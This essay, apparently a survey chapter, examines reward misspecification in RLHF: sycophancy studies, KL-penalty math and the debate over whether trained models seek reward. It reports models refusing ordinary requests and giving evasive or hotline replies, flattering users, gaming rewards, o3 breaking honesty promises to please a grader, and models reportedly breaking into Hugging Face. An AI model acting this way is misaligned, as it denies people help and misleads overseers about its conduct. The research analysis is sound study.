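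As expected from these figures, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on the kind of checklist used in training from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its score on separate criteria written by physicians from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Length wasn't the main cause of the drop, since cutting the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria unchanged.

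Grouping the same criteria and giving reward for a group only when the answer met all of them recovered a third of the loss. The paper's full method also cancels a group's reward when the answer has a serious failure, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model. A language model, not physicians, applied those criteria, so the scores don't directly measure patient benefit. The problem depends on the subject. In writing and general dialogue, two AI judges preferred the models trained on ordinary checklists to the untrained one.

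### Evasion and refusal

An assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) point out in *Constitutional AI*. Anthropic's earlier assistants had this problem to a lesser degree. To train them, Anthropic had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless of two replies, and a refusal is usually a safe choice. The assistants often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request they could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation.

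Other companies' chatbots had similar faults. In 2023, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which just means stopping a program, because it treated the process as something that could be hurt. Lambert cautions against blaming RLHF alone for such refusals, which also reflected the instructions companies gave their deployed models and the guidelines for their training data. These refusals have since become less common.

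In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately produced evasion. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, with a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and total words. These features might impress a client who can't judge the law. The reward didn't depend on whether the model answered correctly, or whether it answered at all.

Accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%, almost entirely because fewer replies gave an answer in the required form. The share that did dropped from 90% to 10.9%, while the average reply grew from 107 words to 193. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it did answer, but that sample is too small to show that it had kept its legal ability.

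Sahoo and Shenk also consider a model that can write equally long, jargon-filled and citation-heavy text whether or not it gives an answer. They prove that, under this kind of reward, a policy that never answers earns at least as much as any policy whose text has the same features on average, and strictly more than a policy that sometimes gives short, plain answers.

Under the proposition, evasion is an optimal policy but not the only one. A model that wrote the same essay and then added "Answer: Yes" would get the same reward. But because the reward doesn't count answers, even a slight penalty for answering is enough to eliminate them. In the experiment, replies were limited to 256 tokens, but the reward for length continued past that limit. As replies grew longer, the answer at the end was often lost. The researchers can't tell how much of this happened because the model learned to avoid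 answering and how much because the limit cut its answers off. They suggest testing the trained model with a higher token limit.

How bad this is depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0, the average value fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the original model was barely better than guessing. But a client might mistake 193 words of legal prose for advice. The researchers extracted case names from a sample of the trained model's replies. Every name passed an automatic check of its form, but that check can't establish whether the case exists.

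### Stock reassurance and lecturing

Constitutional AI was partly an attempt to make models less evasive. A language model guided by written principles chooses the less harmful of two replies, and a reward model learns from those choices. Bai and colleagues found that too much training against this reward produced new faults. The models could be overly harsh with people who sent harmful prompts, or could add stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". When asked whether white people are superior to other races, one model correctly answered no and condemned the idea, then told the user they were worthy exactly as they were and offered to listen.

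A phrase that raises the reward only slightly can end up in almost every reply. Suppose a comforting sentence adds 0.2 to the score of any reply. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the judge would prefer the version with the sentence only 55% of the time, yet the reward-optimal policy would always include it. A KL penalty reduces this effect. If the base policy uses the sentence in 5% of replies and training maximises λ × reward − KL, the share rises to 74% at λ = 20 and 99% at λ = 40.

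Stronger preferences in the training data produce larger differences in score and so more extreme behaviour. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a score gap of 4.6, and a 60% preference to a gap of 0.4. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it gave probabilities close to 0% or 100%, and Bai and colleagues got better results by limiting these to between 40% and 60%. They also rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies, which seemed to help, though they judged this by impression.

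In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained an assistant using a judge that applied roughly one principle, to do what is best for humanity. One version, which used no data about helpfulness, seemed to perform best after about 250 steps of reinforcement learning. With further training, it frequently opened its replies with "I am not designed to" or "I am not qualified to".

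Kundu and colleagues printed the model's replies to the same questions at different stages of training. When asked what it would do if it were invisible for a day in a high school, the model at first suggested pranks. After 100 steps, it said it would watch people and avoid playing tricks. After 500, it said it wasn't designed to answer, described itself as a tool for tasks such as setting reminders, and offered resources for support hotlines. The researchers suspect that the missing helpfulness data caused this change. The two printed examples are too few to show how often it occurred.

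Reassurance can be what a distressed person needs, and a model is sometimes right to send someone elsewhere. But a model that answers a playful question with a hotline number is responding to a need the person never expressed.

### Why ratings can miss the harm

People rate a response based on what they know and feel at the time. The shop's customer doesn't know what was in the product table, and someone who gives up after a refusal may leave no rating. In other cases, someone else is harmed. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed a personal conflict with an AI. Those who got a sycophantic AI rated its replies 0.38 points higher for quality and were more inclined to use it again. They were also 1.08 points more certain of being in the right and 0.53 points less willing to repair the relationship. The other person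 in the conflict, who may have deserved an apology, could not rate the advice.

Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving method to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common severe problem, but it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This is a correlation, and the researchers note that some people may simply want to defer to an AI.

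Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or had no AI conversations. Users of the sycophantic AI found it more helpful throughout. By the end they were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral AI (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In another of the paper's studies, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. They tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

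Other evidence is more reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to an AI before deciding. The AI offered 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people with opposite leanings were 0.22 standard deviations closer together with the conversation than without it. The AI also improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people further apart.

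The researchers attribute this to useful information outweighing the flattery. A version prompted to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't drive them apart. Participants also found it less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to conflict with the preference Ibrahim and colleagues found, but they compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, on personal matters, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary, mildly sycophantic AI with an extreme one. People may like a little flattery but dislike a lot. If so, a reward that accurately matched their tastes would push a neutral model towards mild flattery but no further, though a learned reward model might not reproduce that limit.

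### Better raters and later ratings

One reply is that these are failures of measurement, which better raters and longer-term feedback would correct. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the withdrawn update, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Better instructions for raters can help. In the tests for *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic told crowdworkers that if two replies were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that explained its objections. Under these instructions, an assistant trained on ratings from the old instructions was rated less harmless in the later stages of its training. Bai and colleagues suspect that it was becoming more evasive, which the old instructions had rewarded. But Anthropic already knew about the evasiveness when it wrote the new instructions, whereas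 OpenAI's expert testers sensed something wrong with GPT-4o without identifying it, and the company had no agreed way to weigh their unease against good ratings.

Better information often matters more than greater care. A rater who could see the product table would immediately catch a false claim about a screen that an attentive customer without the table would miss. In the clinical experiment, scoring by the physicians' criteria showed a decline where the training checklist had shown progress. But such knowledge is hard to obtain, and some questions have no reference to check against. If someone asks whether to leave a partner, a rater who reads only that person's account may know less than the user does.

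Later feedback works when people eventually discover the truth, as the shop's customer will about the kind of screen they bought. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 cases in which users sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 other cases, users adopted conspiracy theories or other distorted beliefs that the AI had supported, and apparently acted on them. Most of these users kept their beliefs, so they would probably have given another good rating if asked later. The method could detect only what people said within the same conversation, so it can't show how many changed their minds afterwards.

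The three-week experiment shows that the choice of question matters as much as the delay. Averaging the ratings from every session would still have favoured the sycophantic AI, because people went on finding it more helpful. The question about their social lives revealed only a small difference. By the usual formula, a study would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. A study that large is practical for comparing two versions of a chatbot, but the measure is far too coarse to score individual replies during training.

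Lambert suggests using signs of dissatisfaction that people give without being asked, such as requesting a new answer or closing the tab, but warns that more specific rewards can make training less stable.

Waiting also removes the protection of scoring a reply before anyone acts on it. If the reward is the user's satisfaction a month later, good advice can raise it, but so can making the user more dependent on the assistant or less willing to listen to anyone who disagrees.

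## The difference between reward-optimal, trained and good behaviour

Two teachers might leave a student equally cheerful. The first points out mistakes and explains how to fix them, and the student enjoys making progress. The second praises whatever the student writes. If the proxy reward is the student's cheerfulness, both teachers earn the same reward, and if no other policy could earn more, both are reward-optimal. A designer can't infer from this which teacher's policy training would produce, or that flattery is good teaching. Someone who confuses these questions may mistake a proof about the highest-reward policy for a prediction of what training will produce, or for advice about what to deploy.

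### Which replies training reinforces

Engineers usually train language models with policy gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the model in whatever direction raises its average proxy reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed which replies gain probability along the way. In the simplest case, the model stores a separate number for each reply, called a logit, and a reply with a higher logit is more likely. The logit of reply y changes at the rate

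π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the reply's current probability, r(y) is its proxy reward and V is the model's current average proxy reward. Because the probability multiplies everything else, a rare reply gains ground slowly however high its reward. The table below applies this formula to the frozen lake example, with training time in arbitrary units.

| Training time | Careful reply | Reckless reply | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
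|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 1% | 5.25 | 5.87 |
| 25 | 98% | 0.4% | 5.99 | 7.86 |
| 75 | 98% | 1.2% | 6.02 | 7.75 |
| 100 | 2% | 97% | 8.9 | −9.5 |

The reckless reply has the highest reward, but at first it becomes even rarer, because the logit of the much more common careful reply starts out growing twelve times as fast. An engineer who stopped training at time 25 would have an excellent chatbot, even though the reward has a terrible optimum. One who continued to time 100 would have a chatbot close to that optimum. In between, the average proxy reward hardly changes for a long time, so a flat score wouldn't mean that training had finished.

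Shang and colleagues prove that reward errors have little effect if they concern only outputs that are improbable enough at the start of training. How improbable they must be depends on training time, because the maximum probability the theorem allows shrinks exponentially as training continues. This fits the reckless reply, which was harmless early in training and came to dominate later. Errors are also usually harmless when they leave an output scoring below the model's starting average, because training tends to make such outputs less likely whatever their exact score, but this does not hold if the output was really the best one.

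Some errors in a proxy reward help training. Suppose a model gives a poor answer 69% of the time, a mediocre one 30% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time, with true values of 0, 5 and 10. Training on the true values would at first raise the mediocre answer's logit twelve times as fast as the excellent one's. If the proxy wrongly gave the mediocre answer 0, only the excellent answer's logit would rise. Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre output can stall training for an arbitrarily long time, so a reward that undervalues it can produce a better policy sooner. They also found that rewarding partly correct answers can hinder training if the model starts out noticeably more likely to write those than fully correct ones.

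The theorems assume exact gradients, a single prompt and a simpler model than a neural network. In experiments with real language models, measures of reward model quality that accounted for the harmfulness of each error usually predicted the outcome of RLHF better than simple ranking accuracy did, but they were sometimes still weak predictors.

To apply the formula to the two teachers, suppose the starting model is honest in 20% of lessons, flatters in 5% and is dull in the rest, and that honesty and flattery both earn 0.9 while dullness earns 0.5. Honesty's logit then rises four times as fast as flattery's, even though they earn the same reward. If flattery had been more common at the start, its logit would have risen faster instead.

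Studies of trained models also find that a model's behaviour before reinforcement learning affects what it learns. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says developers could best predict how a language model's behaviour would change during reinforcement learning by combining how common the behaviour was beforehand with its advantage under the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adds that a trait can spread without affecting the reward if it correlates with something that does. For example, if encouraging replies please students and also tend to be flattering, flattery can spread too. But a trait can't spread if no reply displays it, even if it would have earned a high reward.

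A proof that the highest-reward policy is bad is therefore only weak evidence that training will produce a bad policy when training is short and the bad behaviour starts out rare. The same results also show that even a perfect reward doesn't guarantee that training will reach a good policy.

### Whether a trained policy pursues reward

A policy could earn high reward without aiming at it. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argued that we should usually expect this. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward.

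Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is processing information about rubbish and bins when it is rewarded, so the update strengthens those computations. The update doesn't automatically create and reinforce a thought about the button. Later, the robot may become clever enough to understand what the button does, but by then it aims to put rubbish away. It can foresee that if it pressed the button, it would be trained to press buttons instead. On Turner's account, this gives it a reason to leave the button alone. Similarly, if the honest teacher earns its reward while working out where an algebra proof went wrong, training strengthens its ability and tendency to find errors in proofs.

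Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not eventually produce policies whose goal is reward, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making that their main aim. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If the robot gets reward exactly when the rubbish reaches the bin, a policy whose goal is reward has no advantage over one whose goal is a tidy room.

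Some theorems guarantee convergence to the reward-optimal policy, but Turner argues that their conditions don't hold for capable agents in the real world. For instance, an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Turner therefore recommends that designers stop looking for objectives that would be safe to maximise and instead ask which habits of thought a given reward would build.

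Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 work on human feedback, disagreed in the comments. In a system that understands the world well, the rule "select actions that I expect would lead to reward" will tend to earn more reward than trying to complete the task, so Christiano expects training to favour it over time. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that small differences between reward and task are enough for this to happen. Suppose students give honest help the top rating in 95 lessons out of 100 but would rate flattery higher in the other five. A teacher that aims for high ratings does as well as an honest one in the 95 lessons and better in the five, so every round of training gives it a slight edge.

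Steven Byrnes defended part of Turner's view, arguing that an agent that has come to care about the task may deliberately avoid situations that would teach it to care about reward. Christiano replied that this would produce a task-focused agent only if reward and task agreed perfectly in practice. That condition seems reasonable for a robot whose only possible exploit is a button it has never touched, but not for a chatbot whose raters have many small biases.

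The argument also covers fewer systems than its title suggests. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited it to policy gradient methods that don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports Gwern Branwen's argument that reward is the target of a broad range of other reinforcement learning algorithms. An agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward clearly aims at reward. Turner also hadn't yet analysed what changes when reinforcement learning starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so reinforcement learning can reinforce thoughts about them from the first step.

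Even if Turner is right, the resulting policy needn't be a good one. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means reasoning about what will earn reward and acting on it. The circling boat hacked its reward but had no concept of reward, and the silent teacher's behaviour likewise requires no thought about DistilBERT. A model that could cheat on a programming test, but solves the problem properly because it expects a grader to notice, is reward-seeking without reward hacking. Turner's argument concerns reward-seeking, so it gives little reassurance about degenerate optima that a policy can reach without reasoning about reward.

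### Evidence from o3 and from varied training

When a grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves just like one that follows the developers. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, told the two apart by changing what models believed about their graders. In the coding tests, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader preferred one harmless style of Python and that users preferred another. For the second copy, they swapped the preferences. They counted it as reward-seeking if the copies then wrote differently, each following the preference its documents gave the grader.

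The grader and users must have opposing preferences for the method to work. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and models inferred that everyone else shared them. A model that adopted the grader's style might therefore have been trying to please its users. To check the improved method, the researchers built three models that each aimed to please a known party. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

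They then examined OpenAI's o3 at different stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. One test measured how often the model broke a promise to be honest with a supervisor when it could not complete its task otherwise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
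| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. Switching the grader's preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early stage and by about 68 at the late one. Across 14 coding evaluations, the late model also followed the grader's preference more than the early one did. Its choices between parties other than the grader changed much less, which makes it less likely that later models simply absorb invented documents more thoroughly.

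The results apply to coding tasks and to versions of o3 without safety training, and the researchers can't rule out an unnoticed difference between the sets of documents. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the same effect. The two studies suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model follow its grader but doesn't always.

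The o3 result is evidence against the idea that training leaves a model caring only about its tasks. It doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, as a reward optimiser in Turner's sense would, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking even if it wants approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding retraining.

*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, which may explain some of the difference between models. Researchers have mostly debated such questions qualitatively. In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduced a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, partly so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

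A crude calculation shows why training on a variety of environments could favour reward-seeking. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts out 1,000 times as common as the general habit of working out what the grader rewards. Training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update that reinforces a strategy multiplies its weight by 1.01. With a single environment, every update reinforces both strategies, so the trick stays 1,000 times as common. With 100 environments, each with its own trick, each trick is reinforced only ten times and grows by about 10%, while the general habit is reinforced 1,000 times and grows about 21,000-fold. The habit ends up roughly 19 times as common as any one trick. *Physics of RL* describes a fuller toy model, in which enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even when it starts out very rare.

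Turner's essay had already noted that a broad curriculum could reinforce thoughts about reward in every task. Training on a variety of tasks gives reward-seeking an advantage over narrow tricks, but trying to help the user is also a general strategy, so reward-seeking gains an advantage over helpfulness only where graders and users disagree. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that fit training equally well, and that some techniques can help better motives fit almost as well.

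Arguments about reward-optimal policies are more relevant to a policy that seeks reward, because such a policy can work out strategies that training never reinforced. Meinke explains in this way why AI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software. Training had surely never rewarded that particular break-in, but it had rewarded the pursuit of high scores. Cohen's argument about the box and the camera depends on an agent that seeks reward, so the o3 result makes the argument's most disputed step more plausible. It does not show that any current model would try to seize control of its reward.

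### The defence of maximisation

Someone who believes in maximising reward can accept everything so far. If a policy earned a high score and behaved badly, they can say, the score was wrong. The defence has three premises:

1. Some ranking of policies captures what we want.
2. We can write that ranking as expected total reward.
3. We should deploy the policy at the top of the ranking.

A bad optimum therefore always comes from a fault in the proxy, not in maximisation. Several earlier cases fit this diagnosis. In the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, the policy that maximises the true reward keeps returning to the terminal goal, and stopping short is optimal only under the mistaken proxy.

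### Whether everything we want fits one ranking

Suppose the flattering teacher's student stays in school longer, while the honest teacher's student understands more. Someone who cares about both may be unable to say which result is better, and may not think them equal either. If the two results were exactly equal, one extra day of school would make the flatterer's result better. If the person still can't say which is better after that day is added, their ranking of outcomes is incomplete.

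*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang to raise the problem of incommensurable values. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be greater. Happiness and justice may be like this too. A reward function gives every policy a number, so it can't represent pairs of policies that we can't compare.

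Designers have to deploy something, but the maximiser can't infer from their choice which teacher they prefer. People who must choose between two careers don't show by choosing that one was better for them. The maximiser can instead give up the complete ranking and ask only for a policy that no alternative beats. There may be several such policies, and designers may pick any of them. This preserves a weaker version of the first premise, but the ranking no longer has a single top, so using a number to put one of these policies first adds a judgement that nobody made.

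This matters in practice when a system serves people who want different things. If 60% of students want blunt criticism of their essays and 40% want gentle suggestions, a teacher that maximises one averaged reward may be blunt with everyone. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes training on a range of plausible rewards instead, so that the policy learns behaviour suited to each rather than only the most common behaviour.

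### Whether a reward can express the ranking

Reinforcement learning researchers call the second premise the reward hypothesis. It states that all goals and purposes can be well described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Abel and colleagues describe a theorem by Michael Bowling and others that gives the exact conditions under which this is true. A reward that depends only on the current situation and action can express a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including completeness, and the fifth concerns time.

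Rewarding each decision separately can't express some simple aims. Suppose designers want a teacher to mark two essays to the same standard, whether strict or lenient. Let s₁ and s₂ be the rewards for marking each essay strictly, and l₁ and l₂ the rewards for marking each leniently. The two consistent policies earn s₁ + s₂ and l₁ + l₂, and the two inconsistent ones earn s₁ + l₂ and l₁ + s₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the consistent policies can't both earn more than both inconsistent ones. In 2021, Abel and colleagues proved more generally that no reward of this kind can express certain tasks.

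Defenders of reward maximisation have a good answer here, which is to let the reward depend on the history. The reward for marking the second essay can then be higher when the teacher marks it the same way as the first. Developers of language models often do something like this already, since they score a whole reply at once.

Attitudes to risk are harder to accommodate. According to Abel and colleagues, Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that rewards that ignore history can't express risk-sensitive aims or aims with several separate criteria. A version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais shows that for some attitudes to risk, adding history isn't enough. Suppose a student can choose between these teaching plans:

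| Plan | Distinction | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people would choose A over B, because A guarantees a pass, but D over C, because failure is likely either way. If a fail is worth 0, a pass p and a distinction d, then preferring A to B requires 0.11p > 0.10d. Preferring D to C requires 0.11p < 0.10d, so no values of p and d satisfy both preferences.

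A defender of reward maximisation may call these preferences a mistake, or say that the table leaves something out. On the second view, failing after turning down a guaranteed pass is worse than failing when a pass was unlikely anyway, so the two failures should get different rewards. With enough such distinctions, a reward can fit almost any pattern of choice, but the designer has to know which regrets matter before writing it.

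The defence also works with a weaker second premise. The reward's highest-scoring policy must be good, but the reward need not rank every other policy correctly. A designer can make any fixed rule of behaviour the highest-scoring policy by giving 1 for each action the rule recommends and 0 for any other. This reward scores actions instead of outcomes, and it fully answers the objection. But it helps only a designer who already knows how the good teacher would respond to every student, and who therefore doesn't need a reward.

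### Whether to deploy the top of the ranking

Philosophers have given several reasons to doubt that we must always choose the best option. These are reasons to question the third premise, even though it seems obvious that we should deploy the better of two policies.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s for choosing an option that is good enough. He had in mind people with limited time and information, but the philosopher Michael Slote later defended satisficing as an ethical view, on which people may stop at good enough even when something better is available. On this view, an honest teacher whose students understand nine-tenths of a lesson does nothing wrong by stopping there.

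The maximiser can reply that searching for improvement has downsides, which a complete ranking of outcomes would count. A teacher who stops because further effort would exhaust everyone is still maximising if the ranking includes that exhaustion. Without such downsides, satisficing seems to allow a teacher to withhold a useful explanation for no reason, as long as the result is good enough. As the philosopher Ben Bradley has argued, an ethical theory shouldn't permit people to make things gratuitously worse. So the ethical case for satisficing is fairly weak. A designer who doubts the ranking itself has a different reason to stop early, because a higher score may come from an error in it.

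Side constraints are a more serious challenge. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick distinguished between treating rights as a goal, so that an agent tries to minimise violations overall, and treating them as limits on what the agent itself may do. Suppose a teacher could persuade five colleagues to stop flattering their students by flattering one student. A policy that minimises flattery would flatter the student, while one that treats honesty as a constraint would not, even though more flattery would result.

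A designer can try to reproduce the constraint by giving a reward-maximising teacher a large penalty for its own lies. Suppose each lie reduces the teacher's total reward by 100. If one lie would improve each of the next 2,000 ratings by 0.1, the teacher gains 200 and loses 100, so it lies. A penalty large enough to outweigh any possible gain prevents this, but it can also outweigh the gain from a statement that only might be a lie, so the teacher may refuse to say anything it isn't certain of. An infinite penalty has the same defect and violates another axiom, continuity. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers consider using constraints as well as rewards to state objectives.

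Finally, a defender of reward maximisation can include every moral consideration in the ranking of policies. If it would be wrong for this teacher to flatter this student, then policies that do so rank lower, whatever else they achieve. Philosophers call this consequentialising a moral theory, and many think it works for most theories. The top policy in such a ranking is the right one to deploy, but only because the designer has already used every other moral judgement to choose it. This makes the defence true by definition, so it gives no reason to maximise any reward that a designer could write. Designers who attribute the problem to a faulty proxy still have to decide how hard to optimise that proxy.

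### What condescension wrongs

We can make the two teachers' results as equal as possible. Suppose the flattered student finds the correct method in a textbook that evening, passes the same exam, stays just as cheerful and never discovers that the praise was empty. If this student still has reason to complain, the reason can't be how things turned out.

Deception is part of it, but condescension doesn't require a lie. A teacher who looks at a failed proof and comments only on the neat handwriting may be telling the truth. The teacher's mistake is deciding, without asking, that the student couldn't handle or use a real answer.

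Stephen Darwall's 1977 distinction between two kinds of respect helps explain this. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's qualities, and people can deserve more or less of it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person when deciding how to treat them. A flatterer fakes appraisal respect without showing recognition respect. An honest teacher may think a student's proof is terrible and still show recognition respect by giving the student reasons, on the assumption that the student can judge them.

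Whether flattery is also paternalistic depends on the definition. Gerald Dworkin (1972) defined paternalism as interfering with people's liberty for their own good, and a flatterer leaves the student free to do anything. Flattery better fits Seana Shiffrin's broader account (2000), on which a person acts paternalistically by substituting their own judgement for someone else's, because they think their own is better, in a matter that is properly the other person's to decide. How much truth to hear about one's own work is plausibly such a matter.

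This also explains why gentleness needn't be condescending. A student who says "I'm exhausted, just tell me one thing that works" has made the decision, and a teacher who complies is respecting it. One useful test is whether the teacher's policy would still work if the student heard it. Explaining what's wrong and how to fix it would pass this test, but praising the work whatever it says, because the student couldn't take the truth, would fail.

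A defender of maximisation can accept much of this. The two teachers produce the same results but act differently, so a ranking of policies can place the honest one higher. A reward based only on cheerfulness was a bad proxy because it left out respect. The remaining dispute is whether respect is a good to be increased or something owed to each person. If it is a good to be increased, flattering one student to secure honesty for five others is worthwhile. If it is owed to each person, the flattered student can object, and only that student can waive the objection.

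If the teacher is a network with no opinion of the student, the judgement may be that of the people who chose the network's reward. They decided that it would answer a question about a proof with whatever reply raised a rating, and the student can reasonably object to that decision.

A third teacher gives the same honest help as the first, in the same words, but only because it believes a grader rewards honesty. The late version of o3 behaved rather like this in the promise test, keeping its word 91% of the time when it believed the grader valued honesty and 13% when it believed the grader valued a finished task. A student would get good lessons from the third teacher and couldn't tell it from the first until the teacher came to believe the grader rewarded something else.

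## Keeping the policy close to a trusted one

A designer who doubts a reward can still train on it while limiting how far the policy moves from behaviour people already trust. In RLHF, the usual limit is a penalty on KL divergence from the base policy. The best policy under this penalty has an exact formula, which shows what the penalty protects and where it fails.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

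Training with the penalty maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where r(y) is the proxy reward of reply y, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one reply to another can't raise the total. The derivative with respect to π(y) must therefore have the same value c for every reply:

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) − β = c

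Solving for π(y), and choosing c so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all replies. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula in the same way and describes the result as the base policy, tilted exponentially by the reward. The frozen lake table for different optimisation pressures follows from this formula, with λ equal to 1/β.

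Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base policy is the prior, e^(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence in favour of y, and the optimum is the posterior. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a judge finds a text inoffensive, and β is 1. The optimal policy is then the base policy conditioned on the judge passing the text. If the base policy writes text A 90% of the time and text B 10% of the time, and the judge passes A half the time and B every time, the optimal policy writes A 82% of the time and B 18% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same reward has the effect of requiring ten such judges to pass the text independently, and B's share rises to 99%.

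On this reading, the penalty is part of what the designer wants, because without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward were perfect, and that few people want a language model that produces only one text. They attribute the success of RLHF to the divergence term, since other methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning also work well. The choice of β matters a great deal, but they concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on how to make it.

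### A one-in-a-million reply

Suppose the base policy gives some reply once in a million times, and the reward model scores it 2 points above all the others, which score the same. At β = 0.1 its weight is multiplied by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Its new probability is

485 / (485 + 1) ≈ 0.998

The resulting policy has a divergence of about 13.8 nats, which incurs a penalty of 1.38, but it gains almost 2 points of reward. If those 2 points are an error, optimisation has turned a reply that nobody would ever have seen into almost the only reply, despite the penalty.

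By the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 2 means a person would prefer this reply 88% of the time, or odds of about 7 to 1. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy weights the same lead as if the odds were 485 million to 1. A single reward model's score hardly justifies that much confidence, especially for a reply so rare that the model's training data probably contained nothing similar.

A larger β would help, but it also limits ordinary improvement. The last column below is for a different prompt, where a good reply has a base probability of 20% and scores 0.3 higher than the others.

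| β | Share of the one-in-a-million reply | Share of the ordinary good reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 0.15 | 38% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 0.08% | 40% |

These values of β are meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward. For any reward, though, the exploit goes from harmless to dominant over a narrow range of β, and a designer who doesn't know how much extra reward the exploit earns can't tell where that range is. Cohen and colleagues had this problem with the silent teacher before they gave up on a fixed penalty.

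If π₀(y) is exactly zero, then π*(y) is also zero, however high the reward for y. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, notes that language models rarely rule out a reply this way, because they give nearly every token some probability, though the probability of a whole sequence can be extremely small.

### Close to the imitator, far from the original

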